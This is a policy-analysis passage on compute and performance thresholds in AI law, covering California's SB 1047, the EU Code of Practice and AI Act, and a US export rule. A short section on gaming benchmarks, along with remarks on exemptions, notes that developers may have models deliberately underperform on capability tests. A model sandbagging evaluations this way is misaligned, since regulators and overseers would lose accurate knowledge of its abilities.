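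This argument holds only if models at the reference level are dangerous. Nobody could have known that in 2024, because nobody had trained one. The threshold of 10^26 was a guess about where danger might start, and a fixed date makes the guess matter more every year. If the threshold was too low, a law with the clause covers a growing number of harmless models, whose developers would have to rely on an exemption such as the one in SB 1047. If it was about right, a law without the clause leaves out a growing number of dangerous models.

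It also assumes that the same ability stays equally dangerous. Opponents reply that defences improve, and in computer security they have a good case. If a 2024-level model can find a flaw in a program, defenders with better models in 2028 can usually find and repair it first, although not everyone installs the repair. Biological defences improve more slowly, because vaccines and detection systems take years to build and the human immune system can't be updated like software. A clause based on general performance can't treat computer security and biology differently, because it reduces all of a model's abilities to one comparison.

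The time defenders have also depends on g. A model that initially costs $120–560 million to train would cost $1 million after about four and a half to six years if g is 3, or about three years if g is 6. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods.

Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2024) partly supports each side. They distinguish an access effect, by which more people can train a model of a given ability as efficiency improves, from a performance effect, by which those who already have a lot of compute get better models from it. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new abilities first and can keep their lead even as older abilities spread. This is a reason to concentrate on the leaders, whose models give early warning of what everyone else will have later. But Pilz, Heim and Brown also conclude that governments will have to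 prepare for dangerous abilities becoming widely available, either by building defences or by intervening in the spread of the most dangerous ones, and a clause with a fixed date is one way to intervene.

Another objection is that once an ability is common, safeguards on one more model achieve nothing. That is true if people can already download an equally able model without safeguards, but if all the earlier models are available only through their developers' services, which can refuse dangerous requests, the first release without safeguards makes a great difference. SB 1047 originally left little room for this distinction. It called a capability hazardous if serious harm would be significantly more difficult "without access to a covered model". Since the clause made every model at the reference level a covered model, help freely available from a hundred of them would still have counted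 as hazardous. As Mowshowitz notes, the June amendments changed the comparison so that help available from exempt models no longer counted.

The strongest complaint is that the duties would fall on small developers. Legislators designed SB 1047's safety plans, tests and reports for companies with nine-figure training budgets. This work does not shrink in proportion to the model, so it would be a far greater burden for an academic group that had spent $300,000. Jess Miers (2024), in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation*, warned that improving hardware would bring smaller developers under the bill within five to ten years. Her warning fits the deleted clause much better than the final version she was writing about, whose $100 million cost floor would exclude developers with small budgets even if chips became cheaper.

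Even there, small developers would come under the law less easily than the cost of compute alone suggests. If better data explains most of the recent gains, as the Epoch AI essay suggests, a university with enough chips may still lack the data to match the reference model. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation gives smaller developers a cheaper way to catch up if they have access to a strong teacher model.

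A drafter could keep the clause and add a cost floor, as Wiener could have done, and a floor well below $100 million would still protect small developers. At Denain and Wu's prices, a $10 million floor would exempt any model trained with less than about 2 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^24 operations, so universities would have little to fear for some years. Whether this is a good compromise depends on whether a model that costs less than $10 million could help someone cause mass casualties. Supporters of the clause who think it could will not agree to exempt the model because its developer has a small budget.

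## Using the same comparison to release models from duties

SB 1047 also let a developer, whatever its budget, avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model was weaker than one already known to be harmless. If a model can't help anyone cause mass casualties, a model that is worse at everything probably can't either.

The California Legislature's April text turned this into two conditions. Writing m for the new model and r for the harmless one, they were

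P_i(m) < P_i(r) on every relevant benchmark i, and G(m) ≤ G(r)

where P_i is the score on benchmark i and G is general capability, which the bill did not define. The harmless model had to be either a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that had already obtained the same relief.

### From April to June 2024

In April the relief was called a positive safety determination, and every developer of a covered model had to consider, before training, whether it could make one. An amendment later that spring renamed it the limited duty exemption and made the assessment optional. The California Legislature's June text relaxed the standard of proof.

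| | 8 April | 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption |
| Assessment before training | Compulsory | Optional |
| What the developer must be able to do | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Provide reasonable assurance" that there is none, which need not mean practical certainty |
| General capability, compared with the harmless model | Not greater | Equal or lesser |

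The change in the last row did not alter the meaning. But the June amendment had also removed the benchmarks that the exemption relied on, so the comparison depended only on general capability, and a model exactly as good as the harmless one could arguably qualify for the exemption. In April, a tie on a single benchmark would have disqualified such a model.

It was unclear in both versions whether the comparison alone was enough. One provision let a developer claim relief if its model was weaker, but the definition of that relief also required the developer to rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A specialised biology model like ESM3 could pass the comparison and still not meet the definition, so a developer that relied only on benchmark scores would have taken a legal risk.

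### A start-up claims the exemption

Suppose the April text had become law, and a start-up plans to train a model in 2026 with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $18–84 million. It expects scores of 72, 61 and 82 on the three benchmarks in common use. A typical model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would have scored 70, 60 and 80, so the equivalence clause covers the start-up's model. A large company already has a positive safety determination for a model that scores 85, 74 and 88. The start-up's model should be weaker on all three benchmarks and in general, so it can claim the same relief. (All the scores are invented.)

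Before training, the start-up has to take official safety guidance and industry practice into account. It then sends the Frontier Model Division, the bill's new regulator, a certificate explaining the basis for its claim, signed under penalty of perjury. The penalty applies to deliberate lies, not honest mistakes. In return, the start-up doesn't have to build a shutdown mechanism, protect the model against sophisticated thieves, or write a safety protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests.

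If the finished model scores 89 on the third benchmark, the start-up's claim was wrong. The bill's 30-day allowance for honest mistakes protects the start-up only if it also stops operating the model until it has met the full duties. As worded, the allowance does not cover a mistake discovered six months later.

A model that is truly weaker could still fail the April test by chance. If it has a 95% chance of scoring lower on each of ten benchmarks, and the results are independent, its chance of scoring lower on all ten is about 60%.

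### How much this helped small developers

Supporters expected only the few companies with the strongest models to have to prove safety from scratch, while developers of weaker models would file a certificate citing an exempt model. This was a good answer to the complaint about cost. The clause would have covered more small developers every year, but most of them could have avoided the expensive duties if models at the 2024 level had proved harmless.

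However, start-ups would have depended on larger companies to go first. Under the tested-performance reading of the clause, a model covered for its performance scores at least as high as the reference model, and every non-covered model scores lower. A start-up's model therefore could not qualify for the exemption by being weaker than a non-covered model. It had to be weaker than a model that was already exempt. Once the assessment became optional, a large company that preferred to follow the full rules had no need to get its model exempted.

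The exemption would also have ended at the level where models became hazardous. A small developer whose model was above that level would have had the full duties even if a dozen companies sold stronger models. This was deliberate, since the exemption was meant for harmless models rather than small companies, but it meant that small developers could not count on permanent relief.

The exemption also didn't remove the legal risk. If the start-up's forecast was wrong, it had to switch the model off, which a large company with several products could survive more easily than a company with one. The provision on comparisons also didn't cover what happened to the start-up if the large company's determination was wrong. The exemption probably resolved most of the worry about money, but much less of the one about liability.

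### Similarly safe models in the European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has a more detailed version of the same idea. The Code is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's obligations, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model, and skip some of the work the chapter would otherwise require.

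The safe reference model must meet three conditions. It must have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The company must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under the first condition, older models can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, so the third condition has to be the main check on their risks.

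The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks", its scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
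- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The less it knows, the further below the reference its own model should score.

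The first and third conditions deal with the specialised model that SB 1047 handled badly. A model with unusual biological training data could score below the reference on every benchmark and still not qualify as similarly safe, because the company knows of a difference that increases the risk. The Code also requires a separate comparison for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose the reference scores 50 on a biology benchmark and 60 on a cybersecurity one, and the new model scores 45 and 68. The new model can count as similarly safe for biological risk, but probably not for cyber risk.

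The relief is narrower than California's. For a risk on which the model is similarly safe, the company doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It must still identify risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and justify the comparison in writing. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. This rule addresses the question that SB 1047's comparison left open.

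The start-up from the California example would get little help from this provision. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about models it developed itself. It counts as knowing enough about another developer's model only if it has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the model's parameters. A newcomer seldom has this for a rival's closed model, so the provision mainly helps established companies that release a series of similar models. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and gives similarly safe models their own heading.

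### Closed models weaker than open ones

A comparison can also justify exempting a model from duties when the reference model is dangerous, provided that anyone can already download the reference model. The European Commission's Code exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable parameters, whether or not the downloadable model is safe. A thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model, because a more capable one is already available to download.

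The same reasoning appeared in a US export rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. Under a new control, 4E091, a company would need a licence to send abroad the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau explained that stolen parameters can be copied and sent anywhere instantly. The rule did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet, and it exempted open models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, since a foreign government could download a better open model.

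The controlled models were therefore those for which

C(m) > 10^26 and P(m) ≥ O(t)

where O(t) is the performance of the best open model at time t. As open models improve, O(t) rises and closed models drop out of the control. If open models trailed the best closed ones by eight months, a leading closed model would need a licence for only about eight months after its release. This is the reverse of an equivalence clause with a fixed reference date, which covers more models each year.

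The exporter normally had to make the comparison itself. The National Law Review suggested that this would be difficult, and noted that a company could ask the Bureau to classify the model instead. The comparison was harder for cloud providers. The rule's guidance listed helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model as a warning sign, so a provider might have had to judge whether a model that did not yet exist would outperform the best open model.

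American officials had also considered using the comparison to justify closer scrutiny. In July 2024 the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, recommended audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than advanced open models. The abilities of these closed models show what open models may be able to do later.

Nobody found out how well the export rule's comparison worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, though people often describe it as rescinded. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also reported in mid-2026 that the rule had not been formally rescinded. Another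 firm, Pillsbury, warns that exporters may still face some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

### Why relief is easier to accept than coverage

These provisions require much the same judgement as a performance-equivalence clause but treat doubtful cases differently. When two models score too close together to rank, as o3 and Grok 4 did on Epoch AI's index, an equivalence clause leaves the developer unsure whether it has any duties. The developer may then break the law unknowingly, and under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to prove in court that the clause covered the model. Under a provision that releases models from duties, a developer keeps its existing duties unless it can show that its model is weaker. Close cases therefore don't have to be settled, and the burden of proof falls on the developer, which has most of the evidence.

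Comparisons used to release models from duties also usually rest on better evidence than those used to extend duties. California's equivalence clause relied on a hypothetical model from 2024, whereas a comparison for relief uses a real model that testers can run under the same conditions. Developers still have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, since a low score now gets them an exemption. The European Code therefore requires companies to use the best available methods for bringing out a model's full abilities.

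The cost of an error does not by itself favour relief. Let q be the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing the comparison, L the expected harm from releasing such a model from its duties, and c the cost of those duties. Releasing the model is worthwhile only if

q × L < c

Suppose the duties cost $2 million, and a dangerous model without safeguards has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage, L, is then $10 million, and relief is worthwhile if q is below 20%. If the possible damage is $50 billion, q must be below 0.2%. The same calculation applies when deciding whether to leave a model out of the law in the first place.

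A regulator can discover an error more easily when a developer claims relief, because the developer has to name the reference model and explain the comparison, which an official can check later. A developer that wrongly decides an equivalence clause doesn't apply may file nothing, and the regulator may never learn that the model exists.

Even so, relief was sometimes hard to defend. California legislators dropped the exemption from SB 1047 within weeks of dropping the equivalence clause. Relief also applies only to models that a law already covers. It can release a large model that has become unremarkable, such as GPT-4, which exceeds the European threshold, but it cannot extend duties to a small model that performs as well as a large one.

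## The arguments for removing California's clause, and the replies

On 5 June 2024, Wiener deleted the performance test, which was SB 1047's only direct means of covering a small model that performs as well as a large one. He publicly explained the amendment as a way to spare start-ups. Critics had other complaints, mainly that the clause was vague and that developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

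### Who asked for the change

Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected in the week Wiener introduced the bill. Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes his argument that the bill covered all models that reached the same performance "regardless of the compute budget required to make them", and so applied to start-ups as well as large corporations. Meanwhile, Wiener was telling the public that the standards applied "only to the largest models, not startups".

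On 8 May, the software trade association SIIA (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other groups wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee opposing the bill and singled out the performance test as unclear. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, but many start-ups and their investors joined them only in May.

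Wiener first signalled a change on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), where he wrote that he was considering amendments to the definition of a covered model. He had met many people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community, and some had raised what he called good-faith concerns that the wording could burden smaller developers and academics. Ten days later, he announced the $100 million cost floor at a town hall, where he said, "We're not looking to cover startups" (Transformer, *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*). In a 1 July letter to a start-up incubator and a venture capital firm, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he wrote that the $100 million requirement came from his commitment not to cover start-ups by accident.

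These statements explain the cost floor, but not why Wiener also deleted the performance test. A cost floor on both tests would have protected the same start-ups. He may have wanted a promise that nobody could dispute. In the July letter, he answered Y Combinator's claim that courts would stretch the bill by pointing to its "very clear" thresholds for compute and cost. That answer would have been harder to give if the bill had still included the words "similar or greater performance".

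Political pressure probably mattered as well. Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener was responding to it, and that Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signalled he would veto any bill that overregulated AI. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that industry lobbyists and false claims had bullied Wiener into the amendment. But about a week before Newsom's warning, and nine days before the Foundation for American Innovation published its call to delete the vague wording, Wiener had already said he might change the definition. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), two of the bill's loudest opponents, apparently did not draft the change, since Wiener was still waiting for a detailed proposal from each of them on 1 July.

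The deletion also helped companies that were not small. For example, the amended definition would have excluded Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the performance test might have covered. An exemption for small businesses would have matched Wiener's stated purpose more closely. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend this approach in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which comments on later California policy. They observe that debates often stall over whether a threshold is too burdensome for one kind of company, when an explicit exemption would work better.

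### Vague wording with penalties attached

The business groups made the vagueness objection most fully in their letter, which quotes the performance test and says there is "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". The objection depends on a company being unable to tell from the wording whether the law covered its model, and on a wrong answer being expensive. The bill allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $20 million excluding labour, the maximum would be $2 million for a first violation and $6 million for a later one.

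The first premise is hard to dispute, because people on each side read the clause differently. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, read it as covering a model that matched the reference on "any of multiple unspecified benchmarks". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, read it as covering a model that was equally good overall. The words "general performance" support Alexander's reading, but a cautious lawyer would have had to plan for both.

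Alexander nevertheless defended the wording, arguing that companies already compare their models on a range of benchmarks, that state officials would offer guidance in doubtful cases, and that a judge would settle any that came to trial. "This is how every law works," he wrote. Wiener made a similar argument about the word "reasonable", which appears throughout the bill. California's Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause harm, and he considered that standard much vaguer than his bill.

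That comparison fits the bill's safety duties better than its definition of a covered model. A duty of reasonable care governs the conduct of people who already know it applies to them, whereas the phrase "reasonably be expected" in the performance test helped determine whether a company had any duties under the bill.

Some laws do define their coverage this loosely. American securities law applies to "investment contracts", which courts identify partly by asking whether buyers reasonably expect to profit from someone else's work. Cryptocurrency companies have spent years in court over whether they sell investment contracts. A law can work with such a test, but the uncertainty costs companies near the boundary money until courts or regulators resolve it. Large companies can afford this more easily than the start-ups Wiener wanted to protect. Alexander himself conceded that the same bill could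 be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it.

The threat of prosecution for perjury was a weaker part of the objection, because it applied only to developers that filed a certificate, for example to claim the exemption for safer models. A developer that decided its model was not covered would not have filed one. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reports that legislators removed the criminal penalties for perjury before they passed the bill, a change that could have answered this complaint without altering which models the bill covered.

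### Judging a model before it exists

The Foundation for American Innovation objected that developers can't always know a model's capabilities before they train it. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, adds that companies would have had to certify a model's safety before they began testing it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to decide whether its model qualified for the exemption before training it, but had to test the model to find out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint in its June 2024 analysis and agreed that the arrangement was confusing. But the Chamber of Commerce overstated its case. The exemption was optional by then, so a developer that could not make the judgement could still train its model if it complied with the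 full duties.

All three groups were criticising the exemption, but the performance test had the same problem because it also required a forecast before training. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the bill was a good start, asked in February how anyone would know what a model would score on the benchmarks.

Supporters could reply that the clause required only a reasonable forecast, and that an honest mistake was not a crime. "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury," Wiener wrote in July. Alexander, a doctor, pointed out that he regularly signs medical forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to prison when a diagnosis is wrong.

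Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but that nobody could know how a judge and jury would view a prediction about AI risk ten years later. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that perjury in California requires "willfulness", not intent. But the firm also says that willfulness includes knowledge of the facts, and a developer that honestly expects a low score does not know that its forecast is wrong.

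Civil liability was a more realistic worry. A developer with a reasonable forecast would have broken no rule when it began training, but a court would have judged that forecast after seeing how well the model performed. A surprisingly high score can look predictable afterwards, especially if the developer had told investors to expect a breakthrough. The bill's 30-day allowance for honest mistakes would not have helped, because it applied only to the exemption.

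Wiener could have reduced this problem by tying each duty to information available at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested that only operational and cybersecurity duties should apply before training, and that developers should have to certify a model's safety only before release, if at all. A drafter could combine this idea with the two tests by using compute to determine whether the early duties applied and measured performance to determine whether a smaller model needed safety testing before release. Nobody would then have to forecast a benchmark score. However, the law would not require developers to protect an unusually efficient model from theft during training.

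### A limit that start-ups could rely on

A small company can plan to stay below a compute threshold, but under the performance test no amount of compute guaranteed that its model would be exempt. From the New World complained that a start-up would face the same regulation as the industry's leaders if it built a more efficient model to compete with them, even if it stayed below the compute limit. The Foundation for American Innovation thought start-ups' fear of "mission creep" was valid.

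Supporters saw covering that start-up as the purpose of the clause. Critics worried that large rivals would have an advantage because they already had lawyers and safety teams. How much this mattered depended on how many small developers the clause would affect.

Mowshowitz thought the clause would affect almost no small start-ups. In February 2024 he counted at most three existing models that could plausibly qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude. The next companies that would need to worry were Meta and the French developer Mistral, which he did not regard as small start-ups. In a comment on Ball's article, an employee of a smaller Californian AI company argued similarly that training a covered model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that any company with that much money could hire a compliance team. Ball replied that everyone knew such models would not cost that much "in the not-so-distant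 future".

Mowshowitz and Ball could both be right, because Mowshowitz was describing 2024 and Ball was describing the years after it. The clause's coverage would have grown every year, although the exemption might have spared many start-ups the expensive duties.

Developers of open models had more to lose from wrongly guessing that the law didn't cover their model. A company that offers its model only as an online service can withdraw it or add safeguards if it later learns that the law applies, but a developer that has published its model's parameters can't recall the copies. Wiener stressed in his open letter that the bill's shutdown duty applied only to copies still in the developer's possession, and that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements. But the bill also required covered developers to test their models and install safeguards before release, and an open developer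 that learned only afterwards that its model was covered could no longer do so.

The cost floor gave small companies a clearer limit, but critics soon objected to it too. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of opponents argued that the cost of a training run is not always easy to determine, and that a regulator would have a reason to investigate companies' finances. They also pointed out that the law could treat two similar models differently. Suppose one company trains a model with just over 10^26 operations at a cost of $105 million. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, a competitor could use the same amount six months later for about $92 million, and the law would cover only the first model. The coalition called this "nonsensical." The performance test could have covered both models, though the coalition was not asking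 for its return.

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless", because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the floor applied to spending on computation for a single model, not to the total a company had raised. The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models. That threshold applied only to new versions of covered models, and no covered models existed.

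### Gaming the benchmarks

If a law depends on benchmark scores, a developer whose model is close to the threshold has a reason to make it score badly. Neither the business groups nor the Foundation for American Innovation made this argument against the clause. Alexander gave the clearest warning, but thought any particular benchmark was too easy to fake and defended the unspecific wording for that reason.

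Developers can also game benchmarks to raise their scores. Mowshowitz considered the possibility that some open models only appeared to match GPT-4 because they had been tuned so heavily to common tests, in which case the clause might have covered weaker models than intended. He had little sympathy for their developers, who could stop gaming the tests or point out that users preferred other models.

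A company that sells access to a general-purpose model has less reason to score low deliberately, because it wants to publish high scores. It could hardly tell customers that its model equals the market leader while telling the attorney general that it does not. The risk of deliberately low scores would be greatest at companies that keep a model for their own use, because they have no such conflict.

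Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute hard to circumvent, but acknowledge that models that perform similarly with different amounts of compute, including distilled models, are a real problem. A developer can stay below a compute threshold without deception by using a more efficient method. Designing the tests carefully is therefore a better response to gaming than deleting the clause.

### Whether clearer wording would have been enough

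By May, the bill had been amended to require the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on the technical thresholds for deciding whether a model was covered, and to update it at least every two years, according to the business groups' letter. The groups said this did not ease their concerns, and they had a point about timing. If the law had taken effect in January 2025, developers would have had no guidance for up to 18 months. Two years is also a long time between updates, because a benchmark can become too easy within months.

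Wiener had several other ways to amend the clause. The table compares their likely effect on each objection.

| Change | Vagueness | Foresight | Start-ups' uncertainty | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the benchmarks and the required scores in the law | Solved until the benchmarks become too easy | Unchanged | Slightly better | Worse |
| Have a regulator publish the list and revise it often | Solved once the list appears | Unchanged | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
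| Have a regulator use unpublished tests | Partly solved | Worse | Worse | Much better |
| Apply the $100 million floor to both tests | Solved only for models below the floor | Solved only for models below the floor | Mostly solved | Unchanged |
| Replace the performance test with a compute threshold that a regulator can lower | Solved | Solved | Better | Mostly solved |

Named benchmarks or an official list would have resolved most of the complaint about vagueness if they came with a required score. Developers still could not have known before training whether their models would reach that score. Publishing the questions would also have made the benchmarks easier to game, although a regulator could name the benchmarks and keep some questions private.

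The last row is close to what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed two weeks after the deletion. The committee thought a regulator should be able to change the compute threshold because, as training data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm. Changing the threshold deals with most of the objections, but it can't single out one unusually efficient model. Andreessen Horowitz objected even to this power, which it thought gave the regulator too much discretion. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting such discretion with a purpose clause, for example one that allows future updates to cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a particular risk.

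The objections were good reasons to rewrite the clause, but only the one about foresight applies to every performance test used before training. A clause that combined measured scores with a cost floor and duties beginning after training would have answered most of the criticism. It would also have been longer and harder to explain than a rule about models costing more than $100 million, and that may have mattered more in a public campaign.

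Deleting the clause did not win over the main critics. Ball agreed that later versions were much better than the original, but still opposed the bill because of its unclear safety standards, unpredictable liability and new regulator. Andreessen Horowitz still called the bill "troublingly vague" in August. In July, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

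### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

The criticism about expensive models applies much more to the final bill than to the April version, which would have covered a cheap model if its general performance was high enough. Suppose a company used distillation to train a $20 million model as capable as a typical 10^26 model from 2024, and as useful to someone planning a biological attack. A performance test based on measured scores would have covered that model, but the final bill would not have, because Wiener had deleted the test and added a cost floor.

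The clause would have done almost nothing about the specialised models that Newsom mentioned, because a protein-design model such as ESM3, or a small model built for hacking, can be dangerous without doing well on general benchmarks. Covering them would have required a separate test for dangerous abilities.

The business groups had made nearly the same criticism in May, when the clause was still in the bill. In a letter copied to the governor's office, they wrote that smaller or less capable models could present much greater risks than larger ones. There is no evidence that the letter influenced his message, but it shows that opponents could make this argument against the bill with or without the clause.

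Keeping the clause would probably not have saved the bill. The clause would have given start-ups a stronger reason to oppose the bill, and Newsom had already warned against overregulation. It also would not have addressed his complaint about high-risk uses, since a model's benchmark scores do not depend on who uses it or for what. Senator Scott Wiener, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". That fairly described the bill after June, but Newsom's complaint was about the smaller models it left out.

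## The EU AI Act's power to designate models below the compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act can cover the small but capable models that the final version of SB 1047 left out. The European Commission, rather than the developer, judges whether a model performs as well as a larger one, and the developer has no extra duties until the Commission designates its model. By December 2026, the Commission had probably never designated a model below the compute threshold.

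### The two routes in Article 51

Article 51 gives two ways for a general-purpose model to come under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

Article 51(1)(a) covers models with "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The legal criterion is therefore capability, with compute as a proxy, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption.

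Article 51(1)(b) covers a model if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in Article 51(1)(a). This is the Act's version of a performance-equivalence clause, although it is broader because it also covers a model's impact.

Neither route changed in 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) approved a package of amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June. The European Commission's consolidated text from late July marks the passages the package amended, and none are in Article 51 or in Article 52, which sets out the procedure.

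Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) does not require any particular amount of compute. A developer that used 5 × 10^24 operations and matched the best models in the world would have a model with high-impact capabilities, and Article 52 would oblige it to notify the Commission. But in its published FAQ, the European Commission says it does not expect developers below 10^25 operations to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model. These developers therefore don't have to make the forecast that SB 1047 would have required, but the rules apply to their models in practice only if the Commission acts. The FAQ is only guidance, since the EU's courts make the final decision on what the Act means, but a developer that relied on it would probably not face a penalty.

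The power also has a lower limit, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The power therefore matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission allows exceptions to the rule of thumb in both directions.

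### Equivalent to which models?

The Act describes the models that a small model is compared with in two different ways. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under this definition, a small model would have to be equivalent to the most advanced ones. In the European Commission's text of recital 111, one of the recitals that explain the purpose of the Act's articles, the small model's capabilities or impact must instead be equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold", meaning models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

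Writing F(t) for the performance of the most advanced models at time t, and R(10^25) for that of models above the threshold, the two tests are

Article 3: P(m) ≥ F(t)

recital 111: P(m) ≥ R(10^25)

The recital's test and the one in Article 3 set similar bars when legislators agreed the Act in December 2023, because few models other than the most advanced had used more compute than the threshold. The gap between them has since widened. When GPT-5 was new, a small model that scored 2.0 on Ho and colleagues' index would have passed the recital's test by easily beating GPT-4 (1.60), which is above the compute threshold. But it would have failed the Article 3 test because it fell well short of GPT-5 (2.65).

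The recital's test also has the weakest-reference problem, since it does not specify which model above the threshold a small model must match. If matching GPT-4 is enough, the power covers more models every year, as a clause with a fixed reference date would. The Article 3 test does not expand in this way.

One argument for the recital's version is that the article's version makes the Commission's power to designate models for their capabilities almost redundant, since a model that equals the most advanced ones already has high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a). Courts usually prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect. But a recital can't override an article, and the power is still useful under the article's version, because the Commission can use a formal decision to tell a developer that the rules apply.

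The Commission's explanations support the Article 3 reading. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's later answers to frequently asked questions also compare a model below the threshold with the most advanced ones. The Commission would probably apply this narrower reading.

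### What the Commission has to consider

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. The table sorts them into three groups that are not in the Annex. It shows the criteria as they stood when the Act became law, taken from Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Size | Number of parameters |
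| Size | Quality or size of the training data |
| Size | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training |
| Performance | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each |
| Performance | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use |
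| Reach | Impact on the EU market, which the Annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access |
| Reach | Number of registered end users |

Three of the seven criteria measure size, so they are poorly suited to identifying models that matter despite being small. An efficient model will rank low on parameters, compute and cost, so the Commission would have to base its case on performance or reach. The Annex allows this because it sets no weights or passing score, but a developer could then argue that the Commission weighed the criteria wrongly.

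The protein-design model ESM3 would probably not count as a general-purpose model, despite the reference to biological sequences, because it does not work with human language.

Counts of registered users will understate the reach of an open model, because people can run a downloaded copy without registering. The presumption at 10,000 business users concerns only the model's impact on the market and does not by itself establish systemic risk.

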